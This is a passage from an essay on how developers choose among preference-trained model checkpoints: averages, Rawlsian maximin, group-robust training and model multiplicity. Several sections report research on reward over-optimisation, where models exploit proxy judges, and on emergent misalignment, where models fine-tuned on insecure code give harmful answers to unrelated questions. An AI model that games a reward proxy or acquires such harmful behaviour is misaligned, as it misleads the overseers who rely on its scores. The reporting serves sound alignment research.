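Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

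Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A larger proxy or more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence only made the gold score level off sooner, without raising it at any given distance from the starting model. They compare this effect to early stopping but warn that the result may depend on their settings.

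The pattern still appears in current training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A cheap AI judge scored each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, graded responses to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

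The proposed remedy, ignoring a random part of the criteria at each step, raised the average late score on science from 50.4% to 57.4%, still ten points below the best checkpoint of the ordinary run. Choosing the right checkpoint would have helped more than changing the training, although the best checkpoint's score is partly luck because it was the highest of 30.

How far optimisation can usefully go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model of training that the gain in gold score is at most

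spread × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where "spread" is the standard deviation of response quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling. Nor does more data raise it quickly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In experiments over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the peak gold score grew roughly as the formula predicts. The authors have not yet tested it with human preferences.

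Optimising against a proxy doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. But the risk remains even without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO, which doesn't use one, degrades in a similar way when it moves a model far from its starting point.

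When quality peaks, the developer can't see it in the score that training optimises. They need a separate held-out score precise enough to detect a fall of perhaps three points, and this need for precision favours the micro-average.

### Harm that appears after the task is learned

Some evidence for stopping early comes from studies of emergent misalignment rather than reward models. Betley and colleagues used the term in 2025 for their finding that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on code with security flaws, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters.

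They fine-tuned separate versions of each open model on insecure code and on secure code, with one pass over 5,400 examples and two random seeds. To test for harm, they had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

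Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned on both seeds, and three more were misaligned on one. In five of these seven misaligned runs, the latest checkpoint without a significant difference had at least 90% of the final checkpoint's skill at the coding task. In the other two, it had 87% and 75%.

The harm came late relative to learning the task, but sometimes well before the end of the run. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. "Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

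Early stopping also failed on a second dataset. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average when they had made only 39% of their progress on the task. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task skill. The authors suggest that the training content was too close to the behaviour the test measured.

The coding results support early stopping, but not choosing checkpoints by average score on the trained task. The harm didn't show up in that score, and finding the safer checkpoints required a separate test. A defender of averages can reply that the validation set should cover everything people ask, including the unrelated questions on which the model got worse. That would help, but a rare harm would barely change the average even if it were serious.

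### The gold judge's own preferences

In all these studies, a particular judge determines where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold labels may not match what people actually want. Schreiber and Goldstein's test includes the prompt "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should", and people disagree about how that sentence should end. When two AI judges scored the same 100 completions, they agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement).

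Two groups with different preferences could therefore need different stopping points. Suppose the best-of-n formula holds for each group separately, with a = 1 for both, b = 0.2 for a 90% majority and b = 0.5 for a 10% minority. The majority's score peaks at d = 2.5 and the minority's at d = 1. The average score peaks at d = 2.17, where the majority gets 1.23, almost its maximum of 1.25, and the minority gets −0.19, which is worse than with the starting model. Stopping at d = 1 would give the minority 0.5 and the majority 0.8.

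These numbers are hypothetical, since Gao and colleagues used a single gold judge. They show that over-optimisation is a reason to stop optimising at some point, but the best point depends on whose scores go into the average.

### Comparisons and strength of preference

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how much they care. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda count, if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up. The Borda count is a voting score equal to a response's average chance of beating another one. The model ranks this way because, at the best fit, its predicted wins for each response equal the response's actual wins, so a response with more wins needs a higher score.

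Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the response they value more. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A.

Whether B is the better choice depends on utilities that the comparisons don't reveal, because different utilities can produce the same comparisons. If A's supporters feel strongly, the 60% who favor A might value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the 40% who favor B might value them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. If B's supporters feel strongly, the 60% might value them at 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and the 40% at 0, 1 and 0.5.

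| Response | Average win rate | Average utility if A's supporters feel strongly | Average utility if B's supporters feel strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| B | 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 20% | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The same arithmetic applies if A, B and C are checkpoints and the developer ranks them by average win rate. B comes first, but if the developer removes C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the comparison includes C, a checkpoint that nobody would release.

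Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to a minority with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US scheme for low-income students. Training on pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

The paper also gives conditions under which pooling works. If people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average utility. The variation is not the same for every response when some are much more contested than others, as with the grants.

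### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own. If s measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

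(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with unlimited people. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worse one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 10% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while 90% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.048. With s = 4.6, the minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other response only slightly more than half the time. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, like every other response, so the data don't distinguish it from the rest. Yet its average utility is 0.10, compared with 0.043 for the others.

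Some methods do worse than the bound. Training on a pooled reward model, with no limit on how far the language model may move from the reference model, has a distortion between 2.34 and about 5.5 at this value of s. Gölz and colleagues note that the same result covers public leaderboards that rank whole models by fitting one Bradley-Terry score to everyone's votes. With a limit on KL divergence, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular response the reference model rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons and does worse on the responses the language model can realistically produce.

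An alternative called Nash learning matches the lower bound in both settings. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the standard method against the exponential result. They analyse a version that caps the reward scores, focusing on the mismatch between the training comparisons and the reference model's own responses, and conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback is "a decent utilitarian aligner". One of them, Nika Haghtalab, also co-wrote the original paper.

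Actual losses can be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees, then measured people's utility using held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, measured against the best fixed choice for that group. A method that could serve groups differently reduced this to 1.08. Choosing a coffee is very different from answering contested moral or political questions, but the study shows that a developer with ratings can measure distortion directly.

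### Reweighting and asking for ratings

Defenders of averages can change the weights to answer the objection that the micro-average counts comparisons rather than people. If a minority supplies 10% of the comparisons but accounts for 20% of use, each minority comparison should count twice and each majority comparison 0.89 times. In the earlier example with four checkpoints, this changes the choice from B to C. With the validation set of 2,000 comparisons, it raises the standard error only from 0.97 points to 1.02. The developer must know which group made each comparison and each group's share of use, which the unweighted average doesn't require. Giving each rater equal weight is a partial fix that requires only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

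Siththaranjan and colleagues propose asking people for ratings to learn how strongly they prefer a response. They show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares recovers each response's average utility, which comparisons can't always do. In the three-response example, honest ratings would show whether A's or B's supporters feel more strongly.

That works only if one person's 0.5 means the same as another's, which is the comparability that Harsanyi's argument also needs. A developer might try to correct for different uses of the scale by stretching each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. This gives A, B and C averages of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the same as their win rates, so B wins again even if A's supporters really do feel more strongly. If the developer leaves the ratings alone, people can gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering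 to those with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous".

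## The case for choosing by the worst-served group

The maximin rule, short for "maximise the minimum", ranks candidates by their worst-group score alone. A developer who follows it has to know which group is worst off, but doesn't have to measure how strongly people feel or weigh one group's gain against another's loss. In the four-checkpoint example, the rule selects D.

### Rawls's argument

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed it in 1939 for decisions under uncertainty. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, he asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. But Rawls's chooser has no basis for assuming an equal chance of being anyone, so they guard against ending up in the worst position.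 Rawls thought this caution was reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, when gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and when the alternatives include outcomes that people could hardly accept.

The result is his difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of "the least advantaged members of society". *A Response* (2024), an article on Rawls's contractualism, quotes that wording from his later work. Rawls also defended the principle as a form of reciprocity, remarking that it contains an "implicit reference to equal division as a benchmark" (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Starting from equality, those who end up with more shouldn't gain at the expense of those who end up with less. Moving from D to C would break that condition, because the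 majority would gain four points while the minority, already behind, would lose three.

Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin lets a bad outcome decide everything, however unlikely it is. Philosophers still disagree about what people behind the veil of ignorance would choose. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would reject the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) defend it in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, replying that his examples treat a group's choice as if it were one person's gamble, which assumes the utilitarian answer from the start.

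### From a just society to a choice of model

The analogy with choosing a model partly holds. Everyone gets the same model, and most users had no say in which group they belong to. The worst-group score is also an average within a group, which is similar to what Rawls intended. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that he gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged *group*, although most readers take him to mean the single worst-off person. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that machine learning researchers have also mostly worked with groups, and explores a version for individuals.

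The analogy is strained in other respects. Rawls's caution was justified because the people choosing don't know their odds of being in each group, whereas a developer usually has some idea of how large each group is. People could also usually accept losing a few points of group fit, though perhaps not if the comparisons concern medical or legal advice.

Rawls wrote his principles for society's main institutions. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) calls it an open question whether such principles can justify a fairness metric for a particular system. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) says researchers tend to use the difference principle alone, although Rawls gave priority to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He also measured advantage in "primary goods" such as income and rights, which don't include how well a model fits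 a group.

Following the principle in each model doesn't guarantee that society as a whole follows it, as *Towards Just AI Systems* and *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) both argue. The group that one assistant serves worst might be wealthy and well served elsewhere. Raising that group's score at the expense of a poorer group would satisfy maximin for that assistant but work against what Rawls wanted.

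A developer therefore can't rely on Rawls's authority alone. The better argument for maximin is that, for the particular product, a low fit for some group would do serious harm that a higher fit for everyone else wouldn't make up for.

### Training for the worst-served group

A selection rule can only choose among models that training has produced, so a developer who cares about the worst-served group may want to change the training as well. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises

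largest over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it

1. picks a group at random, with equal chances, and an example from that group;
2. multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × loss on the example), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1;
3. adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

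Groups with high losses gain weight. If two groups start with weights of 50% each and have losses of 0.7 and 0.3, their weights move to about 60% and 40% after each group is sampled once with a step size of 1.

Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three classification tasks where a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but not in the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples. The table gives test accuracy for the worst-served group, in per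 cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When training ran to full length, group DRO made almost no difference compared with ordinary training on CelebA and MultiNLI. These networks are large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero. A model with no training loss is optimal for both the average and the worst group, which leaves group DRO nothing to reweight. The worst group did badly because what the networks had learned about it didn't carry over to new examples. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points ahead even at full length, although Sagawa and colleagues say that the two methods performed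 similarly on all three datasets.

Group DRO worked much better when the network couldn't fit its training data perfectly. One way to ensure this was to penalize large parameter values 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual, which gave worst-group accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA but didn't help on MultiNLI. The other was early stopping, which here meant training for a small number of epochs fixed in advance. Under either restriction, the model gets some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones.

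Early stopping without group DRO was harmful on two of the datasets. On Waterbirds, it cut the worst group's accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%, although average test accuracy was 93.8%. The model got only 7.1% of that group right even in the training data, because training stopped after it had learned the shortcut but before it had learned the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned the penalty and the number of epochs separately for each method and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Ordinary training then reached worst-group accuracies of 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% on the three datasets, while group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. The paper reports these gains as 10 to 40 points. Average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower with group DRO. Both methods used the same selection rule, so the gains came from training. Ordinary models selected by their worst-group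 score were at most seven points more accurate for that group than ordinary models trained to the end.

One refinement accounts for the fact that small groups overfit more easily. It adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, the small groups do better and the large ones do worse.

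### Why fixed weights are not enough

A simpler approach samples every group equally often, which gives each a fixed weight. In the tuned comparison, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, slightly below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, worse than ordinary training, because groups of equal weight can still differ in difficulty.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights reproduces the maximin solution. If the loss isn't convex, such weights may not exist. Neither a neural network's loss nor a list of checkpoints is convex. Suppose three checkpoints score 80% and 60%, 60% and 80%, and 66% and 66% on two groups. Maximin selects the third, which no fixed weighting would select because one of the first two always has a weighted average of at least 70%.

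If the developer can keep both lopsided checkpoints and serve each user one at random, both groups get 70% on average, so both are better served than under the compromise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies this idea to released models, using votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. On the five most contested pairs of models, two groups picked at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because different models won on English and non-English prompts. Lotteries designed to protect the worst-served group raised its win rate on held-out votes, with a modest loss for the best-served groups.

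### Group-robust training on comparisons

In Sagawa and colleagues' tasks every example has an agreed right answer, so the groups don't disagree with each other. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted the method to human preferences. Their GR-DPO minimises

largest over groups g of (average DPO loss on group g's comparisons)

The algorithm draws a comparison at random from the whole dataset, so large groups come up more often. To correct for this, it multiplies both the loss in the weight update and the step that adjusts the model by N/N(g), the total number of comparisons divided by the number from that group. For a group with 10% of the data, that factor is 10. The rest works as in group DRO. In the paper's convergence proof, which covers only last-layer training, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion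 to N/N(g) for the smallest group. Training may therefore need five times as many steps if the smallest group has 2% of the data than if it has 10%.

Plain reweighting also divides by group size, but its weights never change. When all the groups are the same size, it is identical to ordinary DPO, even if one group's preferences are much harder to learn. GR-DPO would still shift weight to that group.

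GR-IPO does the same with another loss, from a method called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO):

IPO loss = [h − 1/(2β)]²

Here h is the reward margin divided by β, so the training target is a margin of exactly one half. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which can push the model towards giving one answer every time.

Ramesh and colleagues first trained on 300 artificial comparisons from two groups, repeating each experiment 20 times. The groups differed in size (20% and 80%), in how hard their preferences were to learn, or in both. In the main experiments, the robust methods had the lowest worst-group validation loss and chose the best actions for the worst-served group, though their lead over plain reweighting was smaller when only size differed. In some further experiments, selecting by worst-group validation loss would have favoured GR-IPO over ordinary IPO, even though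 GR-IPO chose worse actions for the worst-served group.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred response was the most common answer in that country, and the rejected response was another option picked at random, so minorities within each country had no influence. Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO. It put more weight on the second and fifth groups, on which the model had performed worst before preference training. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data.

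This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two runs also used different rules for lowering the learning rate. The IPO run lowered it when the average group validation loss stopped improving, while the GR-IPO run used the worst-group validation loss. The validation sets also held only 10% of the data, or about 31 questions for China.

Every prompt also named the country, as in "Opinion of people in Japan on", so the model could give each country its own answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that with such labels and a given reward function, the ideal model for the worst-served group is the same one that ordinary training aims for. The groups then compete only because they share a model with limited capacity and data.

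A typical assistant doesn't know which group a user belongs to. Suppose the training data contain only one question, and two groups want opposite answers to it. Let m be the reward margin for the first group's answer. The groups' losses are −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), and the larger loss is smallest at m = 0. GR-DPO would therefore leave the reference model's answer unchanged, whether the groups split 50/50 or 99/1. On a directly contested question, maximin training preserves the advantage of whichever group the reference model already favoured.

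*TPO* (2026) extends group-robust DPO to cases where the preferences, prompts and mix of groups may all differ from those in the training data. Its target margin shrinks as uncertainty about people's preferences grows.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to reinforcement learning without needing group labels. Its method assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. Reinforcement learning then improves the language model, at each step, for the group whose reward is currently lowest. In tests with preferences simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from two groups predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as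 large, accuracy fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. On three datasets, language models trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat their starting point in 56% to 60% of comparisons judged by the second group's standards, while those trained with a single reward model from a ten-to-one mix did so in 45% to 46%. However, MaxMin-RLHF had learned its reward models from equal groups, and its advantage over a single reward model that also had equal groups was only two to eight percentage points, measured on 50 test prompts.

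### Noise in small groups

The worst-group score often depends on the group with the least data. With 200 minority comparisons and a fit of 66%, the standard error is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 200) = 3.3 points

D leads C by three points on the minority's 200 validation comparisons, which is too small a lead to establish that D is better for the group that choosing it is supposed to protect. Scoring both checkpoints on the same comparisons hardly reduces the uncertainty. If they rank a fifth of the 200 differently, D leads by six comparisons with a standard error of about six. Reducing the standard error of one checkpoint's score to one point would take about 2,250 minority comparisons.

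The minimum of several noisy scores is also biased downwards, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance. If every group's true fit is 66% and each supplies 200 comparisons, the lowest measured score averages about 64% with two groups, 62% with five and 61% with ten. This puts models that fit all groups equally well at a disadvantage. A checkpoint with a true fit of 66% for both of two groups gets an average worst-group score of 64%, while one with true fits of 65% and 80% gets 65%, because the 65% group nearly always has the lowest score. The second checkpoint therefore tends to be chosen, even though its true fit for its worst-served group is lower.

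Defenders of maximin can reply that a developer can collect more comparisons from small groups. Oversampling distorts an unweighted micro-average but not a worst-group score. The amount of data needed depends mainly on the smallest group. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee for their groupwise method, a group's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people sampled from it and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

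Sharing information between groups can help too. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the error in MaxMin-RLHF's reward models depends on how much data each group has. The paper's method uses everyone's comparisons to learn features the groups share, and its advantage was largest when the minority supplied little data. This improves training, but the developer still needs enough minority comparisons to check the result.

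Noise matters most when choosing between neighbouring checkpoints. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, worst-group accuracies had standard errors of 1.1 to 3.7 points, about ten times those of the average accuracies, but worst-group accuracy improved by 11 to 41 points. A small validation set can therefore show that a model fails a group badly, even if it can't show which of two neighbouring checkpoints is better.

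### Costs to everyone else

Maximin doesn't recommend making the better-off worse off when this helps nobody. Critics of equality often point out that equality can be achieved this way, which is known as the levelling-down objection. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) explains that the difference principle concerns the absolute level of the worst-off, not the gap between groups.

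But maximin doesn't rule out pointless losses either. If two checkpoints both fit the minority at 66%, they tie, even if one fits the majority at 75% and the other at 70%. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) found that such ties can be common. When it scored the entries to a 2021 search-engine competition by their worst case, 83% of them tied. The usual fix is leximin, which breaks a tie by comparing the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on.

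Leximin doesn't help when a small gain for one group means a larger loss for others. Per 1,000 comparisons in the four-checkpoint example, choosing D over C gets three more minority comparisons right and 36 fewer majority ones. Someone who thinks a poor fit does serious harm may accept losing twelve majority comparisons for each minority one gained, but that trade is hard to defend if the comparisons are about tone or length.

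Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise that mixes the two objectives:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss

where χ (chi) runs from 0 for the pure average to 1 for pure maximin. Applied to the micro-average and worst-group scores of the four checkpoints, the mixture selects C for every χ between about 0.01 and 0.52. A developer who gives the worst-served group some priority but not absolute priority therefore doesn't need to settle on an exact value here. The paper leaves the tuning of χ to future work.

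### Who draws the groups

Whoever defines the groups can decide which model is chosen. Suppose that D's 69% fit for the minority is really 78% for its younger half and 60% for its older half, while C fits both halves at 66%. Maximin selects D if the minority is treated as one group, but C if it is split into these two. Dividing a group can never raise a model's worst-group score, because the model must fit at least one part no better than it fits the whole. If the groups are divided until each contains one person, there is far too little data about each. Rawls's theory has the same difficulty, since his principle's recommendations depend on how the least advantaged group is defined.

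One response is to let an algorithm find the groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sorts training data into two groups between which the model's performance differs as much as possible, then trains the model to narrow the gap. This method needs no personal information, but the groups it finds are easy and difficult data, not communities of people. Someone still has to choose the number of groups, which was two in both studies.

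Another response is to name many groups and let them overlap, so that one person can count as a woman, a parent and a rural resident at once. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee covers overlapping groups if someone lists them in advance. Using many groups makes the outcome less sensitive to any single way of dividing people, but a group that nobody listed has no protection.

### When a low score is not unfair

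A group can have the lowest score even under the best possible model. Suppose that people's choices are predictable 90% of the time on clear-cut prompts and 60% of the time on close ones. If 80% of one group's prompts are clear-cut and only 20% of another's are, the best possible model predicts 84% of the first group's choices and 66% of the second's. No selection rule can raise that 66%, but maximin would still rank checkpoints by small and mostly accidental differences in the second group's score, while ignoring real differences for everyone else.

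Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as a diagnosis, and describe six ways in which groups can differ. For example, the features may be distributed differently, or the same features may lead to different outcomes. In all six cases, the best possible predictor may perform better for some groups than for others, even with unlimited and representative data.

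They propose adding a controlled evaluation. The developer reweights the whole population's cases so that some variable, such as the type of prompt, has the same distribution as in the group, and then compares the scores. This would eliminate the gap in the example above. On US census data, differences in features accounted for more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, adding each person's group as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

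The controlled comparison can also miss real failures. If groups differ only in their features, a very bad model that ignores group membership will pass it, as will the best possible model. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves the fairness goal and that the labels are unbiased. They did not study preferences, where a group's own judgement is the target.

A defender of maximin can accept the criticism and measure each group against its own best achievable result, as Brodkey and colleagues did in their coffee study. Serving coffees at random gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.12, lower than the 1.28 under Nash learning, so learning from the whole population's preferences made some groups worse off. Among the four checkpoints, C does best by the same standard. It leaves the majority one point and the minority three points below the best that any checkpoint gives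 them, while D leaves the majority five points below. But if every candidate comes from a run dominated by the majority's comparisons, a checkpoint can come close to the minority's best available result and still serve the minority badly, because that result may be poor.

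## The case for a stated choice among near-equal models, or for keeping several

Averaging and maximin both rank the candidates by a score and keep the top one. But the leading candidates' averages are often too close to separate them. In the four-checkpoint example, B and C differ by 0.1 points on the micro-average and by eight points for the minority. Some researchers conclude that a developer in this position can choose on other grounds and owes people a reason for the choice. Others would keep several models, so that each group can keep the one that fits it best.

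### How common ties are in preference training

Lin and colleagues published their search for DPO settings. They trained Gemma-7B with 12 combinations: one, two or three passes over the data, two values of β and two step sizes. Validation accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. They kept the combination with the highest accuracy, which used two passes and β = 0.03, but another with three passes and β = 0.1 scored 80.4%.

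Chance alone could produce most of these differences. When Lin and colleagues repeated the winning setting with three random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the other settings vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about one point, and 11 of the 12 settings are within two standard deviations of the top score. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in this dataset, so the experiment can't show whether the 12 models would have suited different people.

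The smaller a group is, the more two models with similar micro-averages can differ in how well they fit it. For example, if the micro-averages are one point apart and the models fit the majority equally well, their fit to a minority with 10% of the comparisons differs by 10 points.

Models with nearly equal validation scores are also likely to disagree on questions that divide people, because giving the less popular answer to such a question lowers accuracy only slightly. If a share p of people prefer one answer, a model that gives the other loses 2p − 1 in accuracy on that question, or 10 points for a 55/45 split. If such questions make up 5% of the validation set, a model that gives the less popular answer to all of them scores only 0.5 points lower overall than one that gives the more popular answer.

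### From underspecification to a duty to give reasons

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later called the resulting problem "underspecification". The data and the held-out score don't determine everything the developer cares about, such as how well the model works in new conditions or how accurate it is for a particular subgroup, so chance determines the rest. Underspecification is different from choosing the wrong target, as when a healthcare system predicts patients' costs instead of their needs.

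Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use this observation to argue about what developers owe the people a model affects. They start from classifiers whose accuracy is "functionally indistinguishable", such as 97.8989% and 97.8990%. Such models may use different features, or use the same features differently, and may classify the same person differently. Once the developer has fixed the prediction target, changing any later decision, from the choice of training examples to the random starting parameters, could have led to another model that was just as accurate.

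Higher accuracy does not guarantee that models will agree more. Black and colleagues prove that as a model's error approaches the lowest possible, its predictions approach those of the ideal predictor. But they argue that real models are far from that limit, and that the more flexible models which achieve higher accuracy also vary more between training runs. Their theorem also requires every case to be more predictable than a coin toss. That condition fails when people split evenly between two responses and the model has no information about who is asking, so even two models with the lowest possible error can give opposite answers.

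Accuracy can't fully justify the choice of a model when others are equally accurate. If a lender refuses someone a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, it can't defend the refusal by saying that it used the most accurate model. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. If the bureaus have similar data and aims, much of that divergence probably comes from equally accurate models that disagree.

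The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to one particular model among equals, so a developer who picks the one with the smallest disparities hasn't wronged anyone. Black and colleagues add that nobody has to accept an unfavourable model merely because it scored well. They want developers to set criteria beyond accuracy, justify those criteria in writing and consider only models that meet them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think arbitrary decisions matter mainly when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm and the same people lose everywhere.

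In preference training, looking for alternatives can take little extra work. A search over settings already produces the candidates, and the developer would need to keep and test the ones they now throw away.

This argument doesn't establish which reasons are good. Someone also has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. With a tolerance of one point, B and C tie in the four-checkpoint example, and a developer concerned for the minority would choose C. D is 3.4 points behind on the micro-average, so choosing it means giving up average performance, and the developer again has to choose between averaging and maximin.

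### Deciding which errors matter

Philosophers of science make a related argument about *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as deciding whether an ambiguous slide of rat liver shows a tumour.

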